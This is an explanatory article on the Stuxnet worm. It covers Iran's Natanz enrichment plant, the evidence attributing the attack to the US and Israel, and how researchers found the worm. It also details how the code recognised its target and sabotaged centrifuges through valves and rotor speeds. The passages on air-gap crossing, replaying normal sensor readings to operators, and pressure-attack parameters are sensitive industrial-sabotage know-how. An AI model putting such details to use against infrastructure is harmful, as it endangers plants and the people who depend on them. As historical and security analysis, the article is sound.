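# Stuxnet and targeting precision in state cyberattacks on infrastructure

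## Natanz, its centrifuges and the operation against them

Stuxnet is a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz, an underground enrichment plant in central Iran, reportedly breaking about 1,000 of them. Earlier malicious programs had stolen data or disabled computers, but had not broken machinery. Security researchers found Stuxnet in 2010, about three years after its first use. It became the best-known example of a cyber operation, an action that a state or its agents carry out through computer networks.

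Stuxnet spread well beyond Natanz, yet there is no public record of it damaging equipment at any other site. Engineers, officials and lawyers who argue about cyber weapons often discuss it because it seems to show that a state can release a self-copying program and still confine the damage to one plant. How far that is true depends a good deal on what the plant was like and how much the attackers knew about it.

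Almost every account of the attack also uses the terms "payload" and "zero-day". The payload is the part of a malicious program that does the intended harm, as distinct from the part that gets the program into a system. A zero-day is a software flaw that an attacker uses before the software's maker knows of it or has fixed it.

### What the centrifuges did

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of uranium-238. Less than one per cent is uranium-235, the lighter form that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to a few per cent for most power stations and much higher for a bomb.

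A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride, a gas made of uranium and fluorine. Operators feed the gas into a slim upright cylinder, the rotor, which spins it more than a thousand times a second. The heavier molecules move towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the middle slightly richer in uranium-235. Separate pipes carry off the richer and poorer gas.

A single centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly, so plants run centrifuges in cascades, in which each stage passes its enriched gas to the next. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, a technical analysis of the attack, Langner (2013) described each of Iran's cascades at the time as 164 centrifuges in 15 stages. The machines in a cascade share piping, so when one fails, the gas pressure around its neighbours changes.

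Iran's centrifuge model, the IR-1, failed often. It was based on a European design from the late 1960s and early 1970s that the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan had stolen. In Langner's assessment, Iran never managed to run it reliably, and it reached at best half its theoretical performance. However, Iran could mass-produce the machines faster than they broke.

The plant's engineers therefore designed a protection system that kept enrichment running despite constant centrifuge failures. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, the valves around it could cut it off from the piping, and staff could replace it while the others kept running. But cutting off several centrifuges in one stage raised the pressure in the others, and centrifuges tolerate very little extra pressure. It strains the rotor and can eventually turn the gas solid. Iran therefore added another valve to each stage to release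 the excess. Langner judged that Iran could not have kept enrichment going without this system. Stuxnet went on to manipulate gas pressure and rotor speed, both weak points that Iranian engineers were already struggling with.

### The controllers and the air gap

Small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers (PLCs) operate such valves and motors. They read sensors and turn equipment on, off, up or down. Kim Zetter, a journalist who wrote a book on Stuxnet, pointed out in testimony printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Fully Operational* (2026) that PLCs and similar devices also run traffic lights, prison doors and water treatment plants. At Natanz, according to Langner, one type of Siemens controller could handle the valves and pressure sensors of six cascades, or 984 centrifuges. Other controllers governed rotor speed.

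Engineers write a controller's instructions on an ordinary Windows computer, in this case with Siemens's Step 7 software, and then load them on to the device. An attack of this kind therefore has three layers: the ordinary computers through which malicious code spreads, the controllers it manipulates, and the physical equipment where the damage happens. An attacker has to understand all three, and knowledge of computers is not much help with the last.

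The control systems at Natanz were also air-gapped, meaning physically separated from the internet. An attacker abroad could not send the code in over the internet, so someone had to carry it in, knowingly or not. Once it was inside, the attackers could not steer it from a distance. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at the security company Symantec, found that the earliest known version could fetch updates, which infected machines then passed among themselves, but that it gave its makers no fine control. They had built it to work alone, so the choice of what to damage had to be in the code before its release. Much of the argument over Stuxnet's precision concerns the checks they wrote into it.

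### From the first preparations to 2010

Iran's enrichment work became public in August 2002, when an Iranian dissident group described secret sites at a press conference in Washington. Under pressure, Iran agreed in November 2004 to suspend the programme while it negotiated with the European Union. The talks stalled in August 2005, and Iran announced that it would enrich uranium at Natanz for the first time. *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, in Zetter's newsletter Zero Day, places the preparations for Stuxnet in the same months.

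Zetter and Modderkolk (2019), in *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran*, reported that the CIA and Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, asked the Dutch intelligence service AIVD for help with the operation in 2004. On 3 November 2005 someone registered the internet addresses that the first known version of Stuxnet would later contact. Visitors to those addresses saw the home page of a supposed advertising agency.

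Early in 2006 the developers tested the sabotage in the United States. President George W. Bush saw the results and, by Zero Day's account, authorised the operation once he understood that it could succeed. The developers updated the code in May 2006. Zetter told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the developers had model centrifuges of the same design and material as Iran's, and had built a makeshift cascade to see how the attack would affect the machines and the enrichment process. Langner suspected that Iran developed its system of pressure-relief valves between 2003 and 2006, which would mean the attackers were studying a system that was barely finished.

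Iran installed its first centrifuges at Natanz in 2006 and had 1,700 by May 2007, according to NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019), a summary of an investigation by the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant. This prompted the United States and Israel to act. The Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD, created a front company to get into Natanz, but the Iranians distrusted it and it never gained access. A second front company, which posed as an installation firm, succeeded. In the autumn of 2007, the AIVD's agent put the code on machines in Iran. On 15 November, an unidentified person submitted a copy to a public virus-scanning service, but no antivirus company understood what it was.

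That copy bears the internal version number 0.5. It closed valves to build up pressure inside centrifuges, and it spread only through Step 7 project files. Its makers set it to stop spreading on 4 July 2009. They compiled a successor on 22 June 2009, and two more versions followed on 1 March and 14 April 2010. The newer versions changed the speed of the rotors instead, and they spread by many more routes, some of which relied on flaws in Microsoft Windows. This wider spread led to the worm's discovery later in 2010. McDonald and colleagues know of other versions that nobody has recovered.

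Analysts disagree about why the attackers changed their method. McDonald and colleagues at Symantec inferred that version 0.5 had not fully achieved what its makers wanted. Langner suggested that by 2009 the attackers had come to see the campaign as a field experiment with a new kind of weapon, and cared less about detection. Zetter attributed the extra spreading to recklessness. All three explanations are inferences from the code and its effects. Symantec's requires the least guesswork about motive, but it does not explain why the attackers accepted a much greater risk of exposure.

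### Who was behind it

The United States and Israel have never acknowledged involvement, as Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program* noted in January 2024. When the US House held a hearing on Stuxnet in July 2025, the chairman described the attack in his opening statement but did not say who was responsible. Dave Marcus of the security company McAfee told the Associated Press (2012) that his industry is very good at working out what a malicious program does but less accurate about who is behind it. The evidence against the two governments comes mainly from what officials have told reporters.

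An early account, published by the New York Times in January 2011, described research in Idaho and tests on centrifuges at Dimona, Israel's nuclear site. RANE's *The U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Alliance* (2011) accepted that this filled in two parts of the story, but objected that the Idaho research did not explain how the worm could single out Iran's facilities.

David Sanger, a reporter at the same newspaper, published a much fuller account in June 2012. He wrote that the operation had begun under Bush with the code name "Olympic Games" and that President Barack Obama had secretly ordered an increase in the attacks during his first months in office, according to PRI's *Obama ordered cyberattacks on Iran, says New York Times* (2012). Within days the Washington Post also attributed the attack to US and Israeli experts, in a report excerpted in Small Wars Journal's *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli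 Experts* (2012). According to ProPublica's summary of Sanger's reporting, Vice President Joe Biden fumed after the worm escaped, "It's got to be the Israelis." The administration nevertheless decided to speed up the attacks. In *Sanger Attributes Stuxnet to United States and Israel*, the legal scholar Goldsmith (2012) considered the attribution credible but noted that it came from interviews with officials whom Sanger did not name.

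In October 2016 James Cartwright, a retired general and former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI about classified information he had given to two reporters. Some of it appeared in a book, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Pleads Guilty*, which does not mention Stuxnet or Iran. The link to Sanger's book comes from press reports such as Anchorage Daily News' *Retired US general charged with lying in Stuxnet leak case* (2016), which also carried Cartwright's statement that he was not the source of the story. The prosecution is good evidence that the book contained real secrets, but it does not establish which passages contained them.

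The Dutch part of the story came from different reporters and, at least in part, from different officials. In late August 2008, before the public had heard of Stuxnet, the newspaper De Telegraaf reported that the AIVD had run a top-secret operation to infiltrate and sabotage Iran's weapons industry, and had recently recalled an agent. Arms Control Wonk's *Sabotage! Dutch-style* (2008) reproduces the key passage. The newspaper report may describe the same operation or a different one.

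Zetter and Modderkolk identified the agent in 2019 as an Iranian engineer who supplied data for developing the code and later delivered it. The Times of Israel's *Dutch mole planted infamous Stuxnet virus in Iran's nuclear program* quoted a source who called him "the most important way of getting the virus into Natanz". In January 2024 de Volkskrant corrected this, reporting that the man was a Dutch engineer, Erik van Sabben, and that the Dutch government had not known of the mission, according to DutchNews' *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024). The newspaper spent two years investigating and spoke to 19 people from the two Dutch intelligence services. SecurityWeek reported that one of the newspaper's sources said the code arrived on a water pump that van Sabben installed. This detail is less certain than the rest because it comes from one person.

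The Dutch government has neither confirmed nor denied alleged Dutch involvement in the operation. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP)* (2024), the responsible minister told parliament that the law on secrecy prevented him from commenting. The parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services behind closed doors questioned two ministers on 18 January 2024 and then saw no reason to ask anything further, according to CIVD's *Annual report 2024* (2025).

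Version 0.5 of Stuxnet shares part of its foundations with Flame, another malicious program, while later versions rest mainly on a different code base. McDonald and colleagues took this difference as a sign that more than one group of developers was at work, which fits a joint project but would also fit other arrangements. Taken together, the evidence makes joint US and Israeli authorship very likely. Details such as how the code crossed the air gap are less certain, and the 2024 correction shows that such details can change.

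### Why the damage had to be slow and hidden

The political aim was to slow enrichment and so gain time to bring Iran back to negotiations. The obvious alternative was a military strike, which Vice President Dick Cheney and others in the Bush administration were urging the president to consider, according to SecurityWeek's *Author David Sanger Says President Obama Ordered Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*.

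This aim shaped how the payload worked. It interfered in short bouts separated by days or weeks of normal running, and affected only some of the centrifuges each time. Zetter told the House Committee on Homeland Security that this pattern rules out an attempt at a single catastrophic blow, which would have looked suspicious at once. If Iran had recognised an attack, it could have cleaned its computers and carried on. If machines kept failing for no visible reason, the plant would lose centrifuges and its engineers would spend months looking for a cause. During each bout, the worm showed operators readings it had recorded during normal running. Fast16, a sabotage program of the same period, also fed engineers false data and seems to have served the same purpose.

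The IR-1's poor quality helped hide the sabotage, because a few more failures would hardly stand out. Official press photographs from 2008 show President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad looking at a control-room screen on which two centrifuges appear as out of service, and Langner took the picture's release as a sign that such failures had become ordinary. The need for secrecy also gave the attackers a practical reason for precision, apart from any legal one. If the payload had wrecked machinery in a factory elsewhere, investigators would have looked for the cause, and the operation at Natanz could have ended years earlier.

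### What a program reaches and what it harms

Some people describe Stuxnet as a precision weapon and others as a worm that got out of control. Zetter's testimony contains both descriptions. They are compatible because the first concerns what Stuxnet was built to damage and the second concerns how it spread.

Stuxnet spread widely, including to machines that had nothing to do with uranium. Its payload acted only where the worm found the particular controllers and equipment that its authors had specified, so most infected computers carried it without any effect on machinery. However, Zero Day reported that some computers outside Natanz crashed, which was also a harm, though a much smaller one than a broken centrifuge.

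Checks in the code do little to limit the consequences of the harm. A program can stop exactly the pump it was meant to stop and still leave a town without water. At Natanz, the consequences went beyond the broken machines. According to Zero Day, Iranian engineers lost confidence in the nuclear programme's computers and equipment after the worm was discovered, and this continued to hamper their work.

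## How the worm was found and its target identified

VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, found the worm on 17 June 2010 while investigating why a customer's computers in Iran kept crashing and restarting. Sergey Ulasen, who handled the case, described it in *The Man Who Found Stuxnet*, an interview with his new employer, Kaspersky (2011). He first suspected a badly configured copy of Windows or a conflict between two programs, but dropped both explanations when he learned that many computers on the network had the same fault, including some with a fresh installation of Windows.

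The partner in Iran who reported the fault was a friend of Ulasen's. They spent a Saturday on the phone, with Ulasen calling from a wedding reception, but didn't find the cause. On the Monday they arranged remote access to an infected machine and, after much work, found the malicious files. Ulasen said he wondered what would have happened without that personal connection.

The files could infect a fully updated Windows computer from a USB stick as soon as someone displayed the stick's contents, which meant the worm used a zero-day vulnerability. They also carried a valid digital signature from Realtek, a legitimate hardware company, so Windows trusted them. Ulasen's team concluded that someone had stolen the signing certificate. Ulasen tried to alert Microsoft and Realtek, got no proper answer from either, and published what he had found.

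### From suspected espionage to sabotage

The worm drew wider attention in mid-July with KrebsOnSecurity's *Experts Warn of New Windows Shortcut Flaw* (2010). The article quoted Frank Boldewin, an independent researcher who had taken the files apart and noticed that they searched for Siemens software used to run factories and power plants. "Looks like this malware was made for espionage," he said.

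Because all kinds of industry use the Siemens software, researchers supposed that someone, probably in China, wanted to copy the designs of industrial plants. This was a sensible guess at the time, since every attack then known had been either crime or spying, as Kim Zetter told the House Committee on Homeland Security. The focus on Siemens showed that the worm had an industrial purpose, but not which industry it was aimed at or what the attackers wanted there.

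The security company Symantec supplied much of the remaining evidence and collected its findings in the *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, last revised in February 2011. On 20 July 2010 its analysts began monitoring traffic from infected computers to the attackers' servers. Each computer reported its name, its internet address and whether it had Siemens's Step 7 software. By late September about 60 per cent of the infected computers were in Iran. The count left out computers without an internet connection, and new reports from Iran stopped on 22 August, probably because Iran had blocked the traffic. Both gaps would tend to understate Iran's share.

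On 6 August Symantec reported that the worm could change the code on a programmable logic controller and hide the change. Spying would not require this, so the worm now looked like a tool for sabotage. Most of its victims were in Iran.

However, a high infection rate in a country does not prove that the attacker targeted it. Singer (2015), in *Stuxnet and Its Hidden Lessons on the Ethics of Cyberweapons*, recalled that many experts thought Iran might simply have had poor defences. To identify the target, someone had to establish what the controller code was for.

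### Langner's team and the Bushehr theory

Ralph Langner, a German consultant on industrial control system security, thought analyzing the worm was Siemens's job. He waited about three weeks after Symantec's August report, saw no thorough analysis from the company, and began his own with a team of three.

Langner's team ran the worm on a controller in their own laboratory. It read the controller's main program and then did nothing. They erased the controller's memory and tried again, and this time the worm requested a particular block of data, which an empty controller could not contain. Langner regarded the request as a programming error, and a very helpful one, because it showed that the code targeted a specific installation and would leave any other alone. He wrote that the team needed only two weeks to work out the plot.

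Langner wrongly identified the target as Bushehr, a nuclear power station that a Russian contractor was building in Iran and that had not yet started up. He had expected an attack there for more than a year. In April 2010, two months before anyone found the worm, he had hinted in a comment on an industry blog at covert sabotage of a power plant that threatened a neighbouring state. Other facts seemed to support his theory. SC Media's *Leading Stuxnet theory points toward sabotage and SCADA inside players* quoted his remark that Bushehr was having technical difficulties, and he noted that the Russian contractor also did business in India, Indonesia and Pakistan, where infections were common.

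Schneier (2010), in *The Story Behind The Stuxnet Virus*, complained that the press had turned Langner's theory into the accepted story. Langner had called it "highly speculative", but other outlets dropped the caveat as they repeated it. People then found supporting clues in the code, such as the word "myrtus", which they linked to the biblical Queen Esther and so to Israel. Schneier pointed out that Israel's enemies could have planted such a clue, or Israel could have planted it to look like a frame-up. He agreed that the worm's very specific changes implied a specific target, but guessed that neither the target nor the worm's authors would ever be known. He also wrongly doubted that Iran had the most infections of any country.

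The worm seems to have reached the Bushehr reactor. The American Nuclear Society's *As the worm turns* cited a New York Times report that the worm had entered the reactor's control system on USB sticks, but found no report of physical damage. Because Stuxnet infected far more computers than it was built to harm, an infection at Bushehr was poor evidence that the reactor was the target.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Stuxnet worm mystery* reported that by September 2010 the enrichment plant at Natanz had become the rival candidate for the worm's target. Comparing numbers in the code with what outsiders knew about Iran's nuclear sites settled the matter.

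### Converters, cascades and inspection reports

Part of the payload targeted frequency converters, which set the speed of an electric motor. Symantec found that the code was written for converters from two manufacturers, Vacon in Finland and Fararo Paya in Iran. The Iranian make strongly suggested that the target was in Iran. The code was also written for motors running within a certain range of high speeds, which pointed to a particular kind of machine.

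In November 2010 the Institute for Science and International Security's *Stuxnet worm targets automated systems for frequency converters* compared those speeds with the centrifuges at Natanz. The highest speed in the code was at the limit of what the centrifuges' aluminium rotors could withstand. After one part of its attack, the code returned the motors to 1,064 hertz, which the institute recognised as the normal speed of the IR-1 centrifuge. A month later, *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) reported that an official from a government that closely followed Iran's programme had given the institute that figure in mid-2008, two years before anyone found the worm. The Bushehr power reactor has no enrichment centrifuges, so the match was strong evidence that it was not the target.

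The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, publishes regular counts of the centrifuges at Natanz. Its February 2010 report recorded that Iran had disconnected the centrifuges in 11 of the 18 cascades in one section of the plant. Albright and colleagues estimated from such reports that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than the IR-1 centrifuge's usual failure rate would explain. In November 2010 President Ahmadinejad admitted that hostile software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges".

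Langner's *417 data structures cascade structure reported damage* (2010) describes code for a larger Siemens controller, the 417, that held a table of six groups of 164 entries. The total, 984, matches the number of centrifuges in six IR-1 cascades. Langner took the estimate of about 1,000 broken centrifuges to mean exactly 984, and suspected that all of them had been attached to one infected controller.

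The table closely matches the plant's design, so it is good evidence of what the attackers had studied. It matches the damage much less well and is poor evidence of how the centrifuges broke. The figure of 1,000 was a rough estimate, and the inspectors had counted 11 disconnected cascades, not six. Symantec also found that the code for the 417 controller was incomplete in the versions it had recovered and could not run.

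Outsiders could also check the groups in the code against official photographs of Ahmadinejad's 2008 visit. A control-room screen in the photographs showed part of the plant's layout.

Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used converters from either manufacturer, because Iran had never told the IAEA which ones it had. Iran also had not let inspectors look closely enough at the control equipment to learn the exact type of controller. A batch of badly made centrifuges might also have explained the failures, but not why the centrifuges took so long to fail. The summary of Symantec's dossier described the target only as a system "likely in Iran, such as a gas pipeline or power plant", although a later passage suggested that the groups of 164 devices could be centrifuge cascades.

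Langner recalls in *Stuxnet analysis* that for months nobody wanted to believe that the target was Iran's nuclear programme. Schneier's complaint suggests instead that journalists had believed it fairly quickly but named the wrong site.

### The record inside the worm

More evidence came from a log that Stuxnet kept inside itself, separate from the code that recognised centrifuges. Each time it infected a computer, it added the time and some details of that computer to the log, which it carried to the next machine. Anyone who obtained a copy of the worm could trace that copy's path back to the first infection.

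By February 2011 Symantec had collected 3,280 copies of the three versions then known. Their logs recorded about 12,000 infections, all of which traced back to ten initial infections at five organisations, each with a presence in Iran. The attackers had infected some of these organisations more than once between June 2009 and May 2010. The worm was common in Iran because somebody had started it there, which largely answered the objection that Iran might merely have had weak defences.

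Symantec did not name the five companies. Kaspersky Lab named them in its November 2014 analysis, *Stuxnet*, after spending two years collecting copies of the worm and matching the network names in the logs to Iranian companies.

| Organisation | Business | Initial infections |
|---|---|---|
| Foolad Technic Engineering | Automation, mostly for steel and power plants | June 2009, April 2010 |
| Behpajooh | Industrial automation | June 2009, March 2010, May 2010 |
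| Neda Industrial Group | Industrial automation | July 2009 |
| Control-Gostar Jahed | Industrial automation | July 2009 |
| Probably Kalaye Electric | Development and testing of centrifuges | May 2010 (three computers) |

The identity of the fifth company is uncertain because it appears in the log only as "Kala", which could mean Kalaye Electric or Kala Naft. Kalaye Electric would make more sense, since it had helped develop the IR-1 centrifuge.

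The list suggests how the attackers hoped to cross the air gap in 2009 and 2010. Engineering contractors carry laptops, USB sticks and project files into plants that have no internet connection, so a worm that infects a contractor may reach the plant. Kaspersky Lab thought this had probably worked. It also noted that the worm collected information from Step 7 projects, so the attackers may also have wanted some of these companies' data. The first infection came only about 12 hours after the attackers compiled the code, which Kaspersky Lab thought almost ruled out delivery by USB stick.

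The logs cover only the copies that researchers collected, a small part of all infections, and Symantec warned that wrongly set computer clocks could have distorted the times. The logs also don't identify the worm's intended target, only where it started. As late as 2014, Kaspersky Lab considered the exact site uncertain and mentioned Fordow, another Iranian enrichment plant, as a possibility. However, its analysis left out the oldest known version of the worm, which contains the clearest evidence of the target.

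### The discovery of version 0.5

In February 2013 McDonald and colleagues at Symantec described Stuxnet 0.5, more than five years after the public scanning service had received its copy.

Until this find, the earliest known copy dated from June 2009. The older version showed that the operation went back to at least 2007, and its preparation to 2005. It also attacked the centrifuges' valves, whereas researchers had thought of Stuxnet mainly as an attack on their speed. Symantec established that it closed valves in six of the 18 cascades in a section of the plant. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) added that this attack was apparently active by late 2007, when Iran was still setting up its first section.

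Version 0.5 also explained the broken code for the 417 controller. In 2011, Symantec had called that code unfinished, while allowing that it might have worked earlier. Version 0.5 contained a working form of it, which showed that the broken code was left over from the original attack.

The evidence for Natanz also became stronger. Version 0.5 read the labels that engineers had given to a plant's valves and sensors, and it was designed for labels that included a section name from A21 to A28. McDonald and colleagues pointed out that public descriptions of Natanz mention sections A24, A26 and A28. The code was also designed for 15 stages of the same sizes as those in Iran's cascades. Any one of these details could be a coincidence, but together they make it unlikely that this version targeted another plant. For the 2009 and 2010 versions, the identification of Natanz depends more on the inspection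 reports and on the likelihood that the attackers kept the same target.

### How far precision gave the target away

Stuxnet was built to damage a specific target and had no operator to tell it when it had arrived, so its code had to contain a description of that target. The details that kept it from wrecking other factories could be read by anyone who took the code apart, and investigators used them to identify Natanz. Precision therefore conflicts with secrecy, because a more exact description protects more bystanders but also leaves investigators with fewer possible targets to consider.

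The worm's precision was also evidence about who made it. Singer took the use of four zero-days at once as a sign of enormous resources and a determination to get in. The remarks of Albright and colleagues on the IAEA are more telling, because they imply that if the target was Natanz, the worm's developers knew things about its control equipment that the inspectors did not. That points to a state with good intelligence sources, but it does not show which state.

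The worm's description of its target was not enough to identify the plant without outside information. Langner's team knew the attack was targeted but first chose the wrong plant. They and others were able to identify Natanz because years of inspections and political attention had left its centrifuges unusually well documented. If the target had been an obscure chemical plant, outsiders might have found no public information to match against the same sort of numbers.

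Zetter told the House Committee on Homeland Security that Stuxnet's extra ways of spreading led to its discovery. Ulasen's account only partly supports this. The worm had spread through a customer's network, but the customer asked for help because the computers were crashing. A worm that spread just as widely without crashing anything might have gone undetected for longer.

Version 0.5 described Natanz in more detail than later versions did, and it spread much more sparingly. A copy was in a public collection by November 2007, but nobody recognised it until researchers had learned from the later versions what to look for. This is only one case, and few people in 2007 were looking for attacks on industrial controllers. Still, it suggests that precise checks do little to expose an operation until somebody has a reason to study the program.

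Schneier wondered whether the worm's wide spread was meant to disguise the target. If so, it worked badly, because the infections were concentrated in Iran and the logs led back there. The worm's checks for its intended target then greatly shortened the investigation. Langner thought his results came out after the attack had done its damage only by chance. He wrote that he could have compromised the mission if he had started sooner.

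## How the code recognised the plant it was meant to damage

Target recognition is the set of checks a program uses to establish whether it has reached the system its makers want to affect. The 2007 version of Stuxnet attacked different equipment from the 2009 and 2010 versions and used different checks, but the checks ran in much the same order. The code first checked for a Windows computer with Siemens's Step 7 software, then for a particular type of controller, then for the right equipment attached to that controller. Even when everything matched, the code waited until the plant had run normally for some time.

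### Valve labels and a month of waiting

Version 0.5, from 2007, attacked the Siemens 417 controllers that ran the valves. It recognised the plant by the labels engineers had given its devices. McDonald and colleagues found that each label gave a device's section, cascade and centrifuge, so the code could compare the whole arrangement of the machines with that of its target.

The code counted the devices that fitted the expected pattern and accepted the plant as a match once the count passed a threshold, so a few missing or wrongly labelled valves would not have stopped the attack. It then selected six of the 18 cascades in a section as the most valuable targets.

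The code then waited about 30 days for enrichment to settle into a steady state. Two years before the discovery of version 0.5, Symantec described a similar rule in *Updated W32.Stuxnet Dossier Available*, having worked it out from the broken copy of this code in later versions. In that copy, the sabotage would begin after 297 days of running across all six groups of machines, or after more than 35 days in a single group. According to Langner, the attack also needed a combination of pressures and other readings that might occur only rarely.

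### Converters and motor speeds

The 2009 and 2010 versions attacked a smaller controller, the Siemens 315. According to Langner, each of these controllers at Natanz governed the motors of one cascade through frequency converters. Symantec's *Stuxnet Breakthrough* credits the tips that led to these converters to a Dutch specialist in industrial networks who had answered the company's call for help. The article and Symantec's longer dossier give four main requirements.

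| Feature | What the code required | Where else it might occur |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | A Siemens 315 with a particular communications module | Many kinds of factory |
| Attached equipment | At least 33 frequency converters made by Vacon or Fararo Paya | Other industries, mainly in Iran for the second make |
| Motor speed | 807 to 1,210 hertz | A small number of industries |
| Running time | About 13 days at such speeds before the first attack | Any plant that runs such motors continuously |

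None of these features alone would have identified Natanz. Albright and colleagues wrote that the controller was widely owned. The Institute for Science and International Security noted that converters of this kind also drive certain vacuum pumps that are common in high-technology industries but not typically used in centrifuge plants. The speeds were more distinctive. Symantec wrote that a conveyor belt in a packaging plant was an unlikely target, and that the United States controls exports of efficient converters that can exceed 600 hertz because they can be used to enrich uranium.

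These checks were looser than those of version 0.5. They did not use the plant's own labels, and 33 converters is only about a fifth of the number in a full cascade.

### What happened where the plant did not match

If the checks failed, the payload stayed inactive, as it had in Langner's laboratory. In the talk *Cracking Stuxnet, a 21st-century cyber weapon*, Langner (2011) said the worm also checked whether the program it was going to alter was running on the controller.

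Industry reports agree with this. *Is Stuxnet a threat to NPPs?* (Peachey, 2011) reports that Siemens knew of 15 infected industrial systems by October 2010 and said the worm had not disturbed the machinery in any of them. A later presentation by Siemens (2021) listed 24 infected computers with its automation software, more than 10,000 other infected computers and no damaged plants. The last figure evidently leaves out Natanz. It covers only damage Siemens knew about, and the company said it had no part in Iran's nuclear programme. The figure is still useful evidence about ordinary customers, who had good reason to call Siemens if their equipment failed.

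The checks had one gap. The later versions still carried parts of the old pressure attack, which the attackers no longer used, but not the part that recognised the plant. Symantec found that if an unrelated 417 controller happened to contain a data block with the same number as one Stuxnet used, the worm could change three bytes in that block and perhaps upset the controller. The attackers' careful description of the target did not prevent this. Such a change required an unlikely coincidence, and there is no public record of one happening.

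### Why a combination of features narrows the field

A requirement for several features at once excludes more plants than any single feature does. How many more depends on whether the features tend to occur together. The share of plants that have both feature A and feature B is the share that have A, multiplied by the share of those plants that also have B:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a region has 10,000 industrial plants. One in 10 uses the right controller, one in 50 has the right converters and one in 100 runs its motors at the right speed. If the three features are unrelated, the expected number of plants with all three is 10,000 × 1/10 × 1/50 × 1/100, or 0.2, so an accidental match would be unlikely.

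However, factories buy high-speed converters to run motors fast. If half of the plants with the right controller and converters also run at the right speed, the last fraction is 1/2 instead of 1/100. Ten plants then match, because the speed check excludes only ten of the twenty that passed the first two checks.

Some of Stuxnet's checks overlapped. A plant with dozens of fast converters that run without a break for two weeks is already quite likely to be a centrifuge plant. The number of centrifuges in a cascade and their normal speed are also linked, because both came from the designs Iran got from A. Q. Khan. Langner notes that Khan supplied the 164-centrifuge layout and that it resembles Pakistan's. A second plant built from the same designs could share all these features.

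The labels in version 0.5, such as A26 for a section of the plant, are names chosen by engineers, and a plant of identical design could use others. The labels therefore helped to distinguish Natanz from such a plant, which further measurements of the centrifuges could not do. The type of controller also helped. Siemens introduced the 417 in 1999 at the earliest, after Pakistan had already tested a nuclear weapon, so Pakistan's older plants would probably not have matched.

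A matching plant inside Iran was more plausible. Natanz had a pilot plant as well as its main halls, and Iran was also building the enrichment plant at Fordow. If either had used enough of the right converters on the right controllers, the later versions would have had no label to distinguish it from the intended target. The attackers may not have considered hitting such a plant a mistake. Langner suggested that the worm's spread could have led them to nuclear sites they did not know about, and a check that accepted any Iranian plant with IR-1 centrifuges would have suited that purpose.

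Exact requirements can also make an attack miss part of its target. Inspectors' figures showed heavy losses in section A26 at Natanz but no obvious widespread damage in neighbouring section A24. Albright and colleagues suggested that Iran might have replaced broken centrifuges in A24 quickly, that the worm might never have reached the controllers there, or that A24 might have had too few of the specified converters. Iran had bought converters from German and Turkish companies, among others, and had changed suppliers several times. If the third explanation is right, A24 escaped widespread damage because of which converters Iran had bought.

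### Limits fixed before release

Because the checks were part of the code, the attackers could test them in advance. They could run the program against a copy of the plant's control equipment, change a detail and confirm that the payload stayed inactive. Symantec thought the attackers must have had such a copy, and Langner thought their test cascade must have held real gas. But these tests could not reveal wrong information about Natanz, because the attackers would have built the same error into both the copy and the code.

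The attackers could not correct a mistake once the payload was on a controller. Langner found no function in the worm that could disable the payload there. The attackers could have stopped sending new attack routines, but they lost that option in August 2010, when Iran blocked the worm's communications. After that, only the original checks limited what the worm did.

Iran later altered the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades. Langner judged that this would have made the pressure attack useless, or at worst crashed the program in a way that Iranian engineers would have noticed. An attack that fails to start is safe for bystanders, but it also meant that the attackers could use such a precise payload for only a limited time.

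A change in something the code did not check could have been more dangerous, or simply unpredictable. Iran was developing a second type of centrifuge, with a rotor of carbon fibre instead of aluminium. The Institute for Science and International Security calculated that Stuxnet's highest speed would put far more stress on this larger machine. The rotor material should withstand it, but other parts, such as the bearings, might not, and the institute expected less destruction overall. If such centrifuges had run on the right converters within the right range of speeds, the code would have attacked them, with an effect its makers had not designed.

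The attackers allowed for some errors in their intelligence. Officials said Iran often ran the IR-1 at about 1,002 or 1,007 hertz, below its normal 1,064, so that fewer machines would break. The code accepted a range of speeds that covered all three. Such a margin makes the code less likely to miss its target, but also more likely to match the wrong plant.

Stuxnet's checks could confirm only that a plant matched the stored description. However strict they were, they could not establish whether the attackers had good reason to damage that plant, or whether they were wrong about what it did or who depended on it.

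### The attack on gas pressure

Both forms of sabotage aimed to break centrifuge rotors. The older one used the plant's protection against accidents to cause the damage. When a centrifuge crashes, its rotor's energy becomes heat and sends a pulse of hot gas into the piping, which can destroy other machines. The Institute for Science and International Security explained that the valves that cut off a failing centrifuge therefore had to close within milliseconds.

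Version 0.5 closed these valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges in a cascade, although nothing was wrong with them. It left the valves open at the stage where gas enters, so uranium hexafluoride kept flowing in while most of the machines were shut off. According to Langner, it also kept the relief valves closed. Pressure rose in the centrifuges that remained open. The attack ended when the pressure reached about five times normal or when a time limit of up to two hours expired. The code then opened other valves, which probably emptied the gas into a cooled tank.

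The institute estimated that at five times the normal pressure, the gas at the rotor wall would be close to turning solid. An uneven solid layer could unbalance a rotor and make it strike its casing. Langner thought the attackers wanted to avoid such an obvious failure and meant only to strain the rotors so that they would break early, often after the attack was over.

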